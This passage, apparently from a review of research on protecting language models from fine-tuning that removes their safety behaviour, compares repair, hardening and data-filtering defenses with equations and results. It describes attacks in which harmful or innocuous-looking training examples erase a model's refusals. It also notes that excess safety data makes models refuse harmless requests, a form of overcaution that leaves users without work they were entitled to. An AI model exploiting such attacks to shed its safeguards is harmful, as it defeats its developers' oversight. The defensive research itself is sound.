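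$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{harmful}}\, D\big(p_{\text{aligned}}(x),\, p_s(x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{task}}\, D\big(p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x),\, p_s(x)\big)$$

Here p_s(x) is the model's answer probabilities after retraining on s, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The repaired model should respond to harmful requests as the aligned model does and to task requests as the fine-tuned model does. The search needs task data, but the provider can reuse the chosen example for other customers, just as the researchers reused it across models and tasks.

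After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a harmful score of 95.5%, and One-shot FT lowered it to 0%. The repair also brought Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B to slightly below their original scores, which were above zero. Mistral went from 23.6% before the attack to 98.5% after it and 16.4% after the repair. When Zhang, He and colleagues mixed the harmful examples with a database-query task, the repair lowered Llama's task accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

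The gradient of a single safety example may explain why one example can be enough. The gradient is the direction in which training on the example moves the weights, and in each layer it is a matrix that can be written as a sum of simple components. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the 20 largest components contained 92% of the gradient's energy (the sum of its squared entries). The directions of these components also overlapped strongly with the main directions of the average gradient over all the safety examples. Different refusals therefore seem to push the model in much the same direction, so one well-chosen refusal can replace many.

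The refusal has to be well chosen. On a Llama-2-7B-Chat model with a harmful score of 95.2%, a refusal to help with malware lowered the score to 16.4%, while two general refusals lowered it to 0%. Adding more examples helped little and reduced task accuracy. The result may not hold everywhere, since Zhang, Yuan and colleagues found a much weaker effect in their own tests of One-shot FT.

Unusually for a repair method, One-shot FT doesn't require access to the model's weights, because the repair is just another fine-tuning job. Zhang, He and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 using ten examples, OpenAI's minimum, and the harmful score fell from 12.4% to 0%. A careful customer could do the same for their own model.

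### An extra adapter for suspicious requests

Every repair described so far changes the model for all requests, including those for the user's task. SLDR (October 2026) trains a small LoRA adapter to restore the refusals and switches it on only when a request looks harmful.

SLDR first chooses two layers for the adapter. It takes the aligned model and makes one layer's weights 10% or 20% larger, then smaller by the same fraction α. Each time, it counts how many harmless requests with alarming words, such as "kill time", the model refuses. If c⁺ is the number of refusals with larger weights and c⁻ the number with smaller ones, the layer's score is

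$$\kappa = \max_{\alpha \in \{0.1,\, 0.2\}} \frac{c^{+} - c^{-}}{\alpha}$$

Strengthening a layer makes the model refuse more if the layer's score is positive and less if it is negative. SLDR selects the layers with the highest and lowest scores. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these are the adjacent layers 13 (+200) and 12 (−185). SLDR then trains the adapter in only these two layers, using 100 harmful requests with safe answers.

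When a request x arrives, SLDR reads the model's internal state r(x) at the highest-scoring layer. It compares this state with stored states from N harmful requests (u) and N harmless ones (b):

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[ \cos(r(x), u_i) - \cos(r(x), b_i) \big]$$

If S(x) is above zero, the request more closely resembles the harmful ones, and the adapter is active while the model answers. Otherwise, the user's fine-tuned model answers without the adapter. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews with poison ratios from 0 to 0.2, SLDR lowered the average harmful score from 11.54% to 0.08% and task accuracy from 92.4% to 92.3%.

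The switch protects task accuracy from the repair. When Zhang, Yuan and colleagues ran the adapter on every request, accuracy on a news classification task was 72.7%, compared with 84.3% with the switch. The harmful score was about the same either way. The choice of layers seems less important. Putting the adapter on all the other layers instead of the chosen ones raised the harmful score from 0.2% to 0.9% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.1% to 0.2% on Mistral-7B, where the score without any defense was 49.4%.

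SLDR combines a repair with a filter on incoming requests. It keeps the damaged weights and uses them for every request that the filter lets through. A provider can rely on this only if it handles every request itself.

### Repair while compressing the model

Before putting a model into service, providers often quantize it, storing its weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory and runs faster. This rounds the weights, which changes the model slightly. Tan and colleagues designed Q-realign to choose the rounding so that it also restores refusals.

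Q-realign starts with the aligned model and trains a simple classifier for each layer to distinguish harmful from harmless requests using the model's internal state h. The classifier computes a·h + b and labels a request harmful if the result is positive. In all three models tested, these classifiers were right more than 90% of the time. After fine-tuning, the internal states for harmful and harmless requests lie closer together, and Q-realign is meant to separate them again.

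Quantization has some adjustable settings, such as how to scale the weights and where to cut off extreme values. Q-realign tunes these settings layer by layer on 150 harmful and 50 harmless requests, with a different goal for each kind. For a harmless request, it minimizes the difference between the layer's output before and after quantization:

$$\lVert W h - \hat{W} \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

The hats mark the quantized versions. For a harmful request, it minimizes

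$$\log\big(1 + e^{-(a \cdot \hat{h} + b)}\big)$$

This loss shrinks as the internal state moves further onto the harmful side of the classifier's boundary, where the aligned model would refuse. Q-realign needs only the harmful requests, not safe answers to them.

Q-realign lowered the average harmful score from 37.3% to 7.6% for Llama-2-7B-Chat models trained on general instructions with poison ratios from 0 to 0.2, and accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 47.9% to 47.2%. These models stored both weights and internal signals with 8 bits. With 4 bits for both, the harmful score was even lower, but MMLU accuracy dropped to 28.4% and the answers became incoherent, so the method needs fairly mild quantization.

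Tan and colleagues repaired a model with 7 billion weights in about 40 minutes on an RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers. A provider that already planned to quantize the model would have spent part of that time anyway.

### What the repairer must hold

All eight methods need access to the fine-tuned weights, or at least the ability to train them further. The table lists what else each one needs. The times come from different experiments and hardware, mostly with models of 7 to 8 billion weights, so they give only a rough sense of scale.

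| Method | Reference weights | Examples | Time | Needs the user's data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESTA | Aligned and unaligned | About 100 harmful questions with answers, to make the unaligned copy | Seconds for the addition | No |
| Safe LoRA | Aligned and unaligned | None | 0.0086 seconds to compute a projection matrix | No |
| SafeMERGE | Aligned, unaligned and safety-trained | Safety examples, if the safety-trained model does not exist yet | Arithmetic only, once the models exist | No |
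| Antidote | None | Harmful examples, to score the weights | About 2 minutes | No |
| Panacea | None | About 1,000 harmful questions with answers | 33.8 extra GPU hours | Yes, during training |
| One-shot FT | Aligned, to choose the example | One refusal, chosen from 256 | 1 to 2 minutes | No, once the example is chosen |
| SLDR | Aligned, to choose the layers | 100 harmful requests with safe answers, and sample requests for the switch | 22 minutes per aligned model, then adapter training for each job and 0.017 seconds per request | No |
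| Q-realign | Aligned, to train the classifiers | 150 harmful and 50 harmless requests, and about 1,000 for the classifiers | About 40 minutes | No |

The times for Antidote and One-shot FT are measurements by Zhang, He and colleagues, and the time for Panacea is from Tan and colleagues.

A provider that developed its own model usually has everything in the table. It has the fine-tuned weights, the aligned model and the user's upload, and it has normally kept a copy of the model from before safety training and the examples used in that training.

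A provider that hosts another company's open-weight model must gather some of these things, but can usually do so easily. Many developers publish both a base model and a chat model. If only the chat model is available, the provider can make an unaligned copy with 100 harmful examples, as Bhardwaj and colleagues did. The provider can get the rest from public datasets such as BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions with safe and unsafe answers. Wang and colleagues took both their harmful and their safety examples from BeaverTails.

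The reference copies have to match the model. A safety vector from one version may not work for the next, so the provider must prepare new copies whenever it offers a new base model.

Most of the methods can also repair models that customers trained long ago, since they don't need the user's data. Panacea, as published, can do this only by repeating the training run, which is a problem if the provider has deleted the data or promised to use it only once.

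How the provider serves its models matters too. With LoRA, it can keep one copy of the aligned model in memory and add a small adapter for each customer. Safe LoRA fits this arrangement well because it multiplies one of the two thin LoRA matrices by a fixed matrix, which leaves the adapter the same size. A safety vector made with LoRA can run as a second small adapter, and SLDR's repair is already an adapter. Q-realign tunes the quantization of the whole model to one customer's weights, so each customer would probably need a separate full copy. For a service with thousands of small customers, these copies could cost far more than the 40 minutes of compute for repair.

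## What does hardening the model beforehand achieve?

Hardening is meant to prevent the damage that repair has to undo. In experiments, it helps most against short fine-tuning runs with few harmful examples. Much of the protection disappears when training runs longer or uses larger update steps.

To harden a model, the developer simulates the damage that fine-tuning will do and trains the model to stay safe despite it. This happens during safety training. Vaccine simulates the damage by disturbing the model's internal signals, and Booster does so by changing its weights.

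### Vaccine: staying safe when the hidden states move

As a language model processes a request, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, to the next. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, ran the same safety examples through a model before and after fine-tuning and measured how far the hidden states moved. The hidden states moved further when the fine-tuning data contained more harmful examples. The researchers suspect that this drift makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests, because the later layers no longer receive the signals they learned to respond to. That is plausible, but the measurement shows only that drift and harmful score rise together.

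Vaccine trains the model to give the safe answer even after such a shift. Let f(w, ε) be the loss on the safety examples for a model with weights w when a shift ε is added to its hidden states. The training solves

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\lVert \varepsilon \rVert \le \rho} f(w, \varepsilon)$$

The inner part looks for the most damaging shift of size ρ or less, and the outer part adjusts the weights so that the safe answer stays likely despite it. To approximate the worst shift, Vaccine computes the gradient g_l of the loss with respect to the hidden state of each layer l:

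$$\varepsilon_l = \rho\, \frac{g_l}{\lVert (g_1, \dots, g_L) \rVert}$$

The denominator covers all L layers, so they share one budget. In a model with two layers, one number per layer and gradients of 3 and 4, a ρ of 2 gives shifts of 1.2 and 1.6. The model then runs again with these shifts in place, and Vaccine updates the weights with learning rate η:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla_w f(w, \varepsilon)$$

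Each step therefore takes two forward-backward passes through the model instead of one. For Llama-2-7B, this raised the time per step from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) also criticizes the memory needed to store the shifts for every layer, and proposes shifting only selected layers. But Huang and colleagues measured an increase of only about 0.1 GB on top of 38.5 GB.

Vaccine's gains in the original experiments were modest. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to classify the sentiment of film reviews, using 1,000 examples. With a poison ratio of 0.1, the harmful score was 48.2% with Vaccine and 55.2% with ordinary safety training, while task accuracy was about 94% with both. With a poison ratio of 0.2, the gap in harmful score shrank to 3.4 points. The hardened model already had a harmful score of 43.8% before any fine-tuning, so Vaccine mostly preserved a level of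 safety that was too low for a provider to accept.

### Booster: slowing the fall of the harmful loss

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Booster*, simulated the attack itself. As in Panacea, let h(w) be the harmful loss, the model's loss on harmful examples. One small step of harmful fine-tuning, of length α, would move the weights to

$$w' = w - \alpha\, \frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert \nabla h(w) \rVert}$$

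Booster adds a penalty for the progress that this step would make. With f(w) as the ordinary loss on safety examples, it minimizes

$$f(w) + \lambda\,[\,h(w) - h(w')\,]$$

Suppose the simulated step lowers one model's harmful loss from 4.0 to 3.0 and another's from 1.7 to 1.6. With λ = 5, Booster's penalty is 5 for the first model and 0.5 for the second, so it favors the second, even though that model's harmful loss is lower both before and after the step. Similarly, in the experiments, ordinary safety training raised the harmful loss from 1.58 to 3.92, while Booster raised it only to 1.74. By this measure, the hardened model starts out closer to giving harmful answers, but harmful training moves it toward them more slowly.

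The update rule is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\big(\nabla f(w) + \lambda\,[\,\nabla h(w) - \nabla h(w')\,]\big)$$

It ignores how w' depends on w, because accounting for that would require second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. Each step still takes three passes, one on safety examples and two on harmful ones. The provider doesn't need many harmful examples. With 50, the harmful score after fine-tuning was 5.1%, although with 20 it was 54.0%.

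On the film review task with a poison ratio of 0.1, Booster lowered the harmful score to 8.3%, compared with 28.3% for Vaccine and 33.7% for ordinary safety training. Task accuracy was again about the same for all three.

But Booster is sensitive to its settings. The harmful score was between 5% and 9% for values of λ from 5 to 20, but 77.2% for λ = 100, much worse than the 27.0% without the penalty. Huang and colleagues found that the best settings differ between tasks, and the provider has to choose them before it knows what its customers will train the model on.

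### What the provider gains and pays

Hardening is attractive mainly because the provider does it only once. In the Booster experiments, safety training took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54, while each user's fine-tuning job still took 0.10 hours. Spread over 1,000 jobs, the extra time comes to about five seconds per job.

The provider also never has to inspect the user's data, which helps when a contract or privacy rule forbids it. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) add in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* that an attacker can't get around the defense by disguising harmful examples, since there is no filter to fool. For the customer, the upload, the training run and the speed of the finished model don't change.

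The cost matters more for a company that trains large models. These experiments started from raw text-prediction models and used about 5,000 safety examples. Commercial safety training is far bigger, so doubling or tripling its length would be expensive, and the provider would have to do it again for each new base model. Commercial safety training also usually includes training on human preferences between answers. The Vaccine paper lists as a limitation that its method extends poorly to this kind of training.

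When a provider hosts another company's chat model, someone else has already done the safety training. Wang and colleagues consider Vaccine inapplicable to such models. The provider could presumably add a round of hardened safety training, but this could change the behavior that customers chose the model for.

Hardening also affects customers whose data would have done no damage. Before any customer fine-tuning, Gemma-2-9B solved 13.8% of grade-school math problems with ordinary safety training, 13.4% with Booster and 9.5% with Vaccine.

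### Combining Vaccine and Booster

Vaccine and Booster act on different parts of the model, so a provider can use both in the same training step. Akram and colleagues call their version VaccineBooster. It computes Booster's two harmful gradients, puts the weights back, finds Vaccine's worst shift and updates the weights with

$$\nabla_w f(w, \varepsilon) + \lambda\,[\,\nabla h(w) - \nabla h(w')\,]$$

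This takes about four forward-backward passes per step, compared with one for ordinary safety training.

Huang and colleagues had already tried almost the same combined update in the Booster paper, using 500 safety examples. Averaged over fine-tuning sets of 500 to 2,500 examples, the harmful score was 41.2% for the combination, 45.1% for Booster and 62.1% for Vaccine. The fourth pass therefore lowered the harmful score by about four points, but it also lowered task accuracy by 0.7 points.

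Akram and colleagues measured separately whether the model refuses and how harmful its answers are. They hardened Llama-2-7B in three ways, then fine-tuned each version for one epoch on 500 harmful examples. Before this attack, all three versions refused all ten test requests. The table shows the results afterward. The moderation score is from OpenAI's moderation tool and ranges from 0 to 1, where lower is safer.

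| Hardening method | Requests refused after the attack | Average moderation score |
|---|---|---|
| VaccineBooster | 20% | 0.315 |
| VaccineBooster, second run | 40% | 0.329 |
| Vaccine alone | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster alone | 50% | 0.401 |

Akram and colleagues see a trade-off in which VaccineBooster produces the least harmful content and Booster alone preserves the most refusals. I find the claim about refusals unconvincing. With ten requests, Booster refused five and VaccineBooster two, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.35). The second VaccineBooster run, with identical settings, gave four refusals. If Booster's penalty protected refusals, a larger λ should also have produced more of them, but the refusal rate stayed between 30% and 40% as λ increased a thousandfold.

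The claim about content has somewhat better support. The moderation score differed by only 0.014 between the two VaccineBooster runs, and it fell to 0.221 when the researchers doubled Vaccine's shift. But this evidence also comes from ten requests and one run per setting, as Akram and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't test a model with ordinary safety training, so we can't tell from the experiment how much any of the methods helped. They also didn't measure task accuracy, because the training data contained only harmful examples. In the table, one pass through 500 harmful examples removed at least half of the refusals from every hardened model.

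### How the protection wears off

Before developing Panacea, Wang and colleagues tested whether hardening lasts. They prepared three versions of Llama-2-7B, one with ordinary safety training, one with Vaccine and one with RepNoise, a hardening method that scrambles the model's internal representation of harmful text. They then fine-tuned all three on data with a poison ratio of 0.1. The models started with different harmful losses, but as training went on, the loss fell and the harmful score rose in all three, though the score rose more slowly in the hardened models. Wang and colleagues concluded that hardening delays the damage but doesn't prevent it.

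They also compared the finished models at several poison ratios, this time including Booster. Each run trained for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples, mostly math problems. The table gives the harmful scores.

| Safety training | No harmful data | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.2% | 27.5% | 45.8% | 56.2% | 67.0% |
| Vaccine | 2.3% | 15.6% | 25.4% | 40.3% | 55.2% |
| RepNoise | 2.7% | 22.2% | 32.0% | 42.9% | 54.0% |
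| Booster | 4.6% | 21.0% | 42.3% | 60.7% | 69.3% |

Vaccine nearly halved the harmful score at poison ratios of 0.05 and 0.1, but reduced it by less than a fifth at 0.2. Booster helped little at 0.1 and did worse than ordinary safety training at higher ratios. Vaccine also lowered other models' math accuracy after fine-tuning. At a poison ratio of 0.1, accuracy fell from 50.3% to 35.5% on Gemma-2-9B and from 65.6% to 53.9% on Qwen2-7B.

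Researchers who propose a new defense have an interest in the old ones looking weak. But Tiansheng Huang, who was first author on Vaccine and Booster, also coauthored Panacea, so the team probably didn't misunderstand those two methods.

I doubt that the choice of λ explains Booster's failure in Wang and colleagues' experiment. They set λ to 100, the value that had ruined Booster in the earlier paper, but they also made the simulated step, α, ten times shorter. For a short step, the harmful loss falls by roughly α times the size of the gradient, so the strength of the penalty depends on the product λα. This product was 1 in their experiment and 0.5 in Booster's default setting. A product of 1 had worked well in the Booster paper, with a harmful score of 6.0%.

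The learning rate is a more likely explanation. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned at a rate of 0.00002, twice the rate in the Booster paper. In a test in that paper with the same model, task, poison ratio, number of examples and number of epochs, the harmful score was 9.5% for Booster, 10.5% for Vaccine and 23.2% for ordinary safety training. At the higher rate, the scores were 42.3%, 25.4% and 45.8%. The hardening settings and some of the data also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate, but it suggests that Booster's advantage depends heavily on keeping that rate low.

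The Booster paper contains evidence that the protection wears off. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 500 to 2,500 film review examples with a poison ratio of 0.1. They trained for 20 epochs each time, so the largest set involved five times as many weight updates as the smallest, as well as five times as many harmful examples.

| Safety training | 500 examples | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
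|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.6% | 33.7% | 63.9% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| Vaccine | 4.5% | 28.3% | 53.6% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| Booster | 3.8% | 8.3% | 20.1% | 33.6% | 50.9% |

At 2,500 examples, Vaccine had almost no benefit. Booster still helped, but half of the model's answers were harmful even with it. A few thousand examples is a normal amount for a customer to have, so a provider could not rely on either method alone if some of that data might be harmful.

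### Antibody: adding protection during the run

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) argue in *Antibody* that hardening is static and may not suit every learning rate or number of training steps. Antibody therefore hardens the model and also changes the user's training run.

Before fine-tuning, Antibody looks for weights around which the harmful loss is flat, meaning that no nearby weights have a much lower one. It measures the steepness as

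$$S(w) = h(w) - \min_{\lVert w' - w \rVert \le \rho} h(w')$$

and estimates the minimum by taking a single step down the harmful gradient. This turns S(w) into Booster's penalty. The difference is that Antibody adjusts the strength of the penalty at every step t:

$$\lambda_t = \max\left\{0,\ \xi - \frac{\nabla S \cdot \nabla f}{\lVert \nabla S \rVert^2}\right\}$$

With ξ = 5, the strength equals Booster's default of 5 when the ordinary safety gradient ∇f has no effect on the steepness. It is lower when safety training is already flattening the harmful loss and higher when safety training is making that loss steeper.

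During hardening, Antibody also simulates a harmful training step and trains the model to give a generic refusal after it, so that refusals remain likely after some harmful training.

During fine-tuning, Antibody gives each of the user's examples a weight. For a request x_i with the user's answer y_i, it compares the probability of that answer with the probability of a generic refusal r:

$$s_i = \log \frac{p(y_i \mid x_i)}{p(r \mid x_i)}, \qquad \text{weight}_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

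The sum covers the examples in the current batch. If a batch had only two examples, with scores of 2 and −1, their weights would be about 95% and 5%. A harmful example has little influence as long as the model is more likely to refuse the request than comply, so Antibody's hardening is meant to keep refusals likely.

Nguyen and colleagues added the parts one at a time for Llama-2-7B, which they fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 80% math problems and 20% harmful.

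| Defense | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| Plus a flatter harmful loss (before fine-tuning) | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| Plus weights on the user's examples (during fine-tuning) | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| Plus refusals after a simulated harmful step (before fine-tuning) | 1.2% | 15.1% |

Flattening the harmful loss cut the harmful score by less than half. Booster reached 9.1% in the same setting, so the adjustable penalty doesn't explain Antibody's advantage. The refusal training doesn't work well alone either. When Nguyen and colleagues added it to Booster without weighting the user's examples, the harmful score fell from 9.1% to 5.3% with 1,000 examples but rose from 44.5% to 48.5% with 2,500. Antibody's good results therefore depend on what it does during fine-tuning.

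That means giving up some of the advantages of hardening. The provider has to change every customer's run, and the training code has to score every example. Each run took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26, which adds up to 200 extra hours over 1,000 jobs. The one-time safety training took 5.8 hours, compared with 1.0 for ordinary safety training.

Antibody's tests also cast doubt on some older results. Nguyen and colleagues found that earlier work had used overlapping data for safety training, attack and evaluation, so they built separate sets. On these sets, ordinary safety training gave an average harmful score of 33.6% over four tasks. Booster still lowered the score to 19.0% and Antibody lowered it to 7.0%, but Vaccine raised it to 40.9%.

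To test whether the protection lasts, Nguyen and colleagues increased the training on math data from 10 to 100 epochs. Antibody's harmful score stayed below 10%, while Booster's rose sharply. With 1,000 examples and a batch size of 16, 100 epochs is about 6,250 weight updates, roughly three times as many as in Wang and colleagues' runs. This is a good answer to the objection about longer training, although the learning rate was only half the one used in those runs. The result may not carry over to other tasks, since Antibody's harmful score was 24.2% after 100 epochs on general instructions mixed with harmful examples.

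Higher learning rates are a bigger problem. Antibody's harmful score began to rise steeply at a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the default, and Nguyen and colleagues list this as a limitation. That rate is not extreme for LoRA, since they used one five times higher for their safety training. A provider could forbid high rates, but customers whose tasks need them would get a worse model. The experiments also varied the number of epochs and the learning rate separately, so they don't show whether Antibody would keep the harmful score low in a long run at a moderately higher rate.

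## What can be done with the user's data and the training run?

A provider can also leave the aligned model as it is. After the user uploads data, it can filter the data, add safety examples or limit how the weights change during training. This lets the provider adapt the defense to the user's actual data.

### Scoring the uploaded examples

The simplest filter is a moderation classifier that scores each example for prohibited content, similar to the upload checks at OpenAI and Microsoft. The score doesn't depend on which model is being fine-tuned, so it can't reflect how much an example would weaken that model's refusals.

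Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, tried to measure that effect directly. SEAL learns a weight σ_i for each of the N uploaded examples z_i by solving

$$\min_{\sigma}\ \sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(z^{\text{safe}}_j;\, \theta_\sigma)$$

Here ℓ is the loss on one example, and θ_σ is the model trained on the upload with each example's loss multiplied by its weight σ_i. SEAL searches for weights σ_i that make this model fit M safe examples well.

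Solving this exactly would take a full training run for every set of weights. SEAL instead trains two copies of the model side by side, one on the upload plus the safe examples and the other on the upload alone. If an uploaded example has a loss of 2.0 in the first copy and 0.5 in the second, learning the safe examples has made it harder to fit, so SEAL lowers its rank. The provider then fine-tunes the model on the top-ranked share of the upload. To save memory, the researchers usually left out the second copy and treated its loss as zero.

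In the main test, the upload had 90,000 ordinary instructions and 22,000 potentially unsafe ones, and SEAL kept 80% of the data for fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GPT-4 then compared the fine-tuned model's answers to harmful requests with those of a model trained on all the data, and preferred the SEAL model's answers 69.3% of the time. When the researchers instead removed 20% of the data at random, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers 56.3% of the time.

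The test was favorable to SEAL in two ways. The share of the data it kept was almost exactly the share of ordinary examples, and a provider wouldn't know that share. The safe examples also came from the same collection as the ordinary ones, so SEAL could have done well partly by recognizing the source. In another test, on the model Merlinite-7B, SEAL kept 20% of the data and improved safety by about 14%. Training on a random 20% improved it by 15%, so the protection probably came from training on less data.

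*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) presents LARF, which filters uploaded examples using the model's internal states. LARF first finds the layer that affects refusals most, using the same test as SLDR. It then averages the internal states at that layer separately for known safe and known unsafe examples, and ranks the uploaded examples by comparing them with these averages. SAFT, which Choi, Du and Li proposed in 2024, uses the upload itself to look for a direction in the internal states that separates harmful from harmless examples, and removes the examples that lie far along that direction.

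### What false alarms cost an honest user

When an upload is harmless, every example a filter removes is a false alarm, so a method that always drops the lowest-ranked 10% discards 10% of an honest user's data.

Filtering the user's data can have little effect on average performance at the user's task. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 49,900 harmless instructions, with and without the 10% that SEAL ranked lowest. On the kind of task in the training data, GPT-4 preferred the filtered model's answers 49.8% of the time, so the two models were about equally good. But filtering also did little to improve safety. On harmful requests, GPT-4 preferred the filtered model 52.6% of the time, compared with 53.5% for a model trained after random removal.

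A filter with a low average false-alarm rate can still remove much of the data that matters most to the customer. Suppose a company uploads 5,000 customer messages, and 200 of them contain threats that the model should learn to pass on to a human. A filter with a false-alarm rate of 2% would remove 100 messages. If all of these contained threats, the model would lose half of its examples of threats.

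SEAL also takes time. Training the ranker took 14 to 20 hours, compared with 16 hours for ordinary fine-tuning on the full dataset. Shen and colleagues point out that the ranker only has to be trained once for each dataset, but almost every customer of a fine-tuning service brings a new dataset.

### Weighting examples instead of dropping them

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, keep every example and adjust its influence during the run. Their method, the Bayesian Data Scheduler, trains the model on the weighted upload and a set of safety examples at the same time. It also updates the weights at each step. Apart from constants and a little random noise, the change in the number w_i behind example i's weight is

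$$\Delta w_i \propto -\sigma_i \left( \ell_i - \sum_{k} \sigma_k\, \ell_k \right), \qquad \sigma_i = \frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_k e^{w_k}}$$

An example loses weight if its loss is above the weighted average and gains weight if its loss is below. With four equally weighted examples and losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2, so the first three gain weight and the fourth loses it. Harmful examples tend to have a high loss because training on the safety examples pushes the model toward the opposite behavior.

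The comparison with the average is essential because when Hu and colleagues let each example's weight change independently, the weights of both harmless and harmful examples all fell, and the model learned the user's task poorly.

With the defense, the harmful score of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned to classify film reviews stayed between 1.1% and 1.8% for poison ratios from 0 to 1. Without a defense, it reached 61.7% at a poison ratio of 0.2. Task accuracy was about 93% or 94% throughout, so the defense did not visibly reduce accuracy for an honest user.

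At a poison ratio of 1, every uploaded example is harmful, so there are no harmless ones to give more weight to. The harmful score was still only 1.8%, so the safety examples must have provided much of the protection. The method doesn't need many of them, since 100 were enough to keep the harmful score at 1.7% when a tenth of the upload was harmful.

False alarms still occur, but they are milder. Most, but not all, harmless examples got a high weight. Because the weights depend on the loss, the method may also give low weights to harmless examples that are difficult or unusual. A film review test would hardly reveal this, because the desired answer is a single label.

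Learning the data weights from scratch for each customer takes effort, so Hu and colleagues also trained a small language model to predict them. After training on film reviews, it assigned weights to an unseen dataset of news articles. The model fine-tuned with those weights had a harmful score of 2.8%.

### The limit of filtering

A filter that removes harmful examples can't stop an attack that uses only harmless ones. In May 2026, Li and colleagues replicated such an attack, which uses just ten question-answer pairs. It reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 74% to 6% and that of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 100% to 22%.

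They tested each model on 50 harmful requests and identified refusals by keywords, so some of the drop may reflect a change in wording. But the original study reported a similar result for a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which complied with about 91% of harmful requests after the attack.

The ten pairs contain nothing that a moderation classifier would flag. SEAL and LARF have a better chance of catching them in principle, because they take into account the effect on the model, but a ranking only identifies the worst examples in a file, and even the best ones may be unsafe to train on. Li and colleagues conclude that providers also need defenses during the training run.

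### Mixing safety examples into the run

The most direct way to preserve refusals is to keep training on them. SafeInstr, a method from 2024, adds safety examples to the user's file and then fine-tunes the model as usual. The recommended amount is 2% to 3% of the file, or 20 to 30 refusals for every 1,000 examples.

In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested SafeInstr with a larger set of 100 safety examples. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, an open-weight Google model, on 1,000 examples of film reviews and harmful answers. The last two columns of the table give the harmful score.

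| Poison ratio | Harmful examples | Safety examples | No defense | SafeInstr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 100 | 34.9% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 100 | 100 | 51.0% | 16.7% |
| 15% | 150 | 100 | 53.0% | 24.2% |
| 20% | 200 | 100 | 54.1% | 32.7% |
| 25% | 250 | 100 | 53.8% | 37.5% |

SafeInstr worked well while the safety examples outnumbered the harmful ones and got steadily worse after that. The provider doesn't know the poison ratio, so it can't be sure how many safety examples to add.

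Lisa, which Tiansheng Huang and others introduced in 2024, keeps the two kinds of data apart. It trains on safety examples for some steps, then on the user's data for some steps, and repeats. With f as the loss on the safety examples and g as the loss on the user's data, round t consists of

$$\tilde{w}_t = \arg\min_{w}\ f(w) + \frac{\rho}{2} \lVert w - w_t \rVert^2$$

$$w_{t+1} = \arg\min_{w}\ g(w) + \frac{\rho}{2} \lVert w - \tilde{w}_t \rVert^2$$

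The second term in each line penalizes moving away from where the previous phase ended, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, each phase runs for a fixed number of training steps and doesn't reach the exact minimum.

A model with a single weight shows why the penalty helps. Suppose that f(w) = w²/2, which is lowest at 0, and g(w) = (w − 1)²/2, which is lowest at 1. Without the penalty, the weight alternates between 0 and 1. The run ends after a task phase, so the final weight is 1, the worse of the two for safety. With ρ = 1, the weight eventually alternates between 1/3 and 2/3, and with ρ = 9, between 0.47 and 0.53. A larger ρ brings the final model closer to a compromise between the two goals.

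According to Li and colleagues, Lisa reduced harmfulness in its original tests even when safety training took up only a tenth of the steps. But in their replication, two models trained with Lisa still had harmful scores of 77.5% and 78.5%.

### How much safety data costs in task accuracy

For simple tasks, extra safety data hardly affects task accuracy. On the film reviews, average accuracy was 94.2% with SafeInstr and 94.3% without a defense. Yi and colleagues' own method, SafeGrad, also trains on safety examples. Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 200 changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, with no consistent trend.

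The weight of the safety loss matters more, but a very large weight lowers accuracy slightly and adds little safety. When Yi and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 100 times the weight of the user's loss, the harmful score fell from 4.4% to 3.4%. Accuracy fell from 93.9% to 92.8%, or about ten more wrong answers on the 872 test reviews.

Math accuracy was harder to preserve. On grade-school problems, it averaged 56.2% with SafeInstr and 60.0% without a defense. SafeGrad reached 66.2%, so safety training doesn't have to make a model worse at math. But a mixture that works for short labels may not work for longer reasoning.

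Task accuracy also doesn't measure one likely side effect. Bianchi and colleagues, who developed SafeInstr, found that too much safety data makes a model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A customer whose model classifies reviews might never notice these refusals, but they would be a serious problem for a medical assistant.

### Removing the conflict from each update

SafeGrad tries to prevent the user's data from undoing the safety training. At every step, it computes one gradient from the user's examples and another from the safety examples. If the two conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, SafeGrad removes the conflicting part of the user's gradient:

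$$g'_{\text{user}} = g_{\text{user}} - \frac{g_{\text{user}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{safe}}$$

It then updates the weights using g'_user + ρ g_safe, where ρ is the weight of the safety loss.

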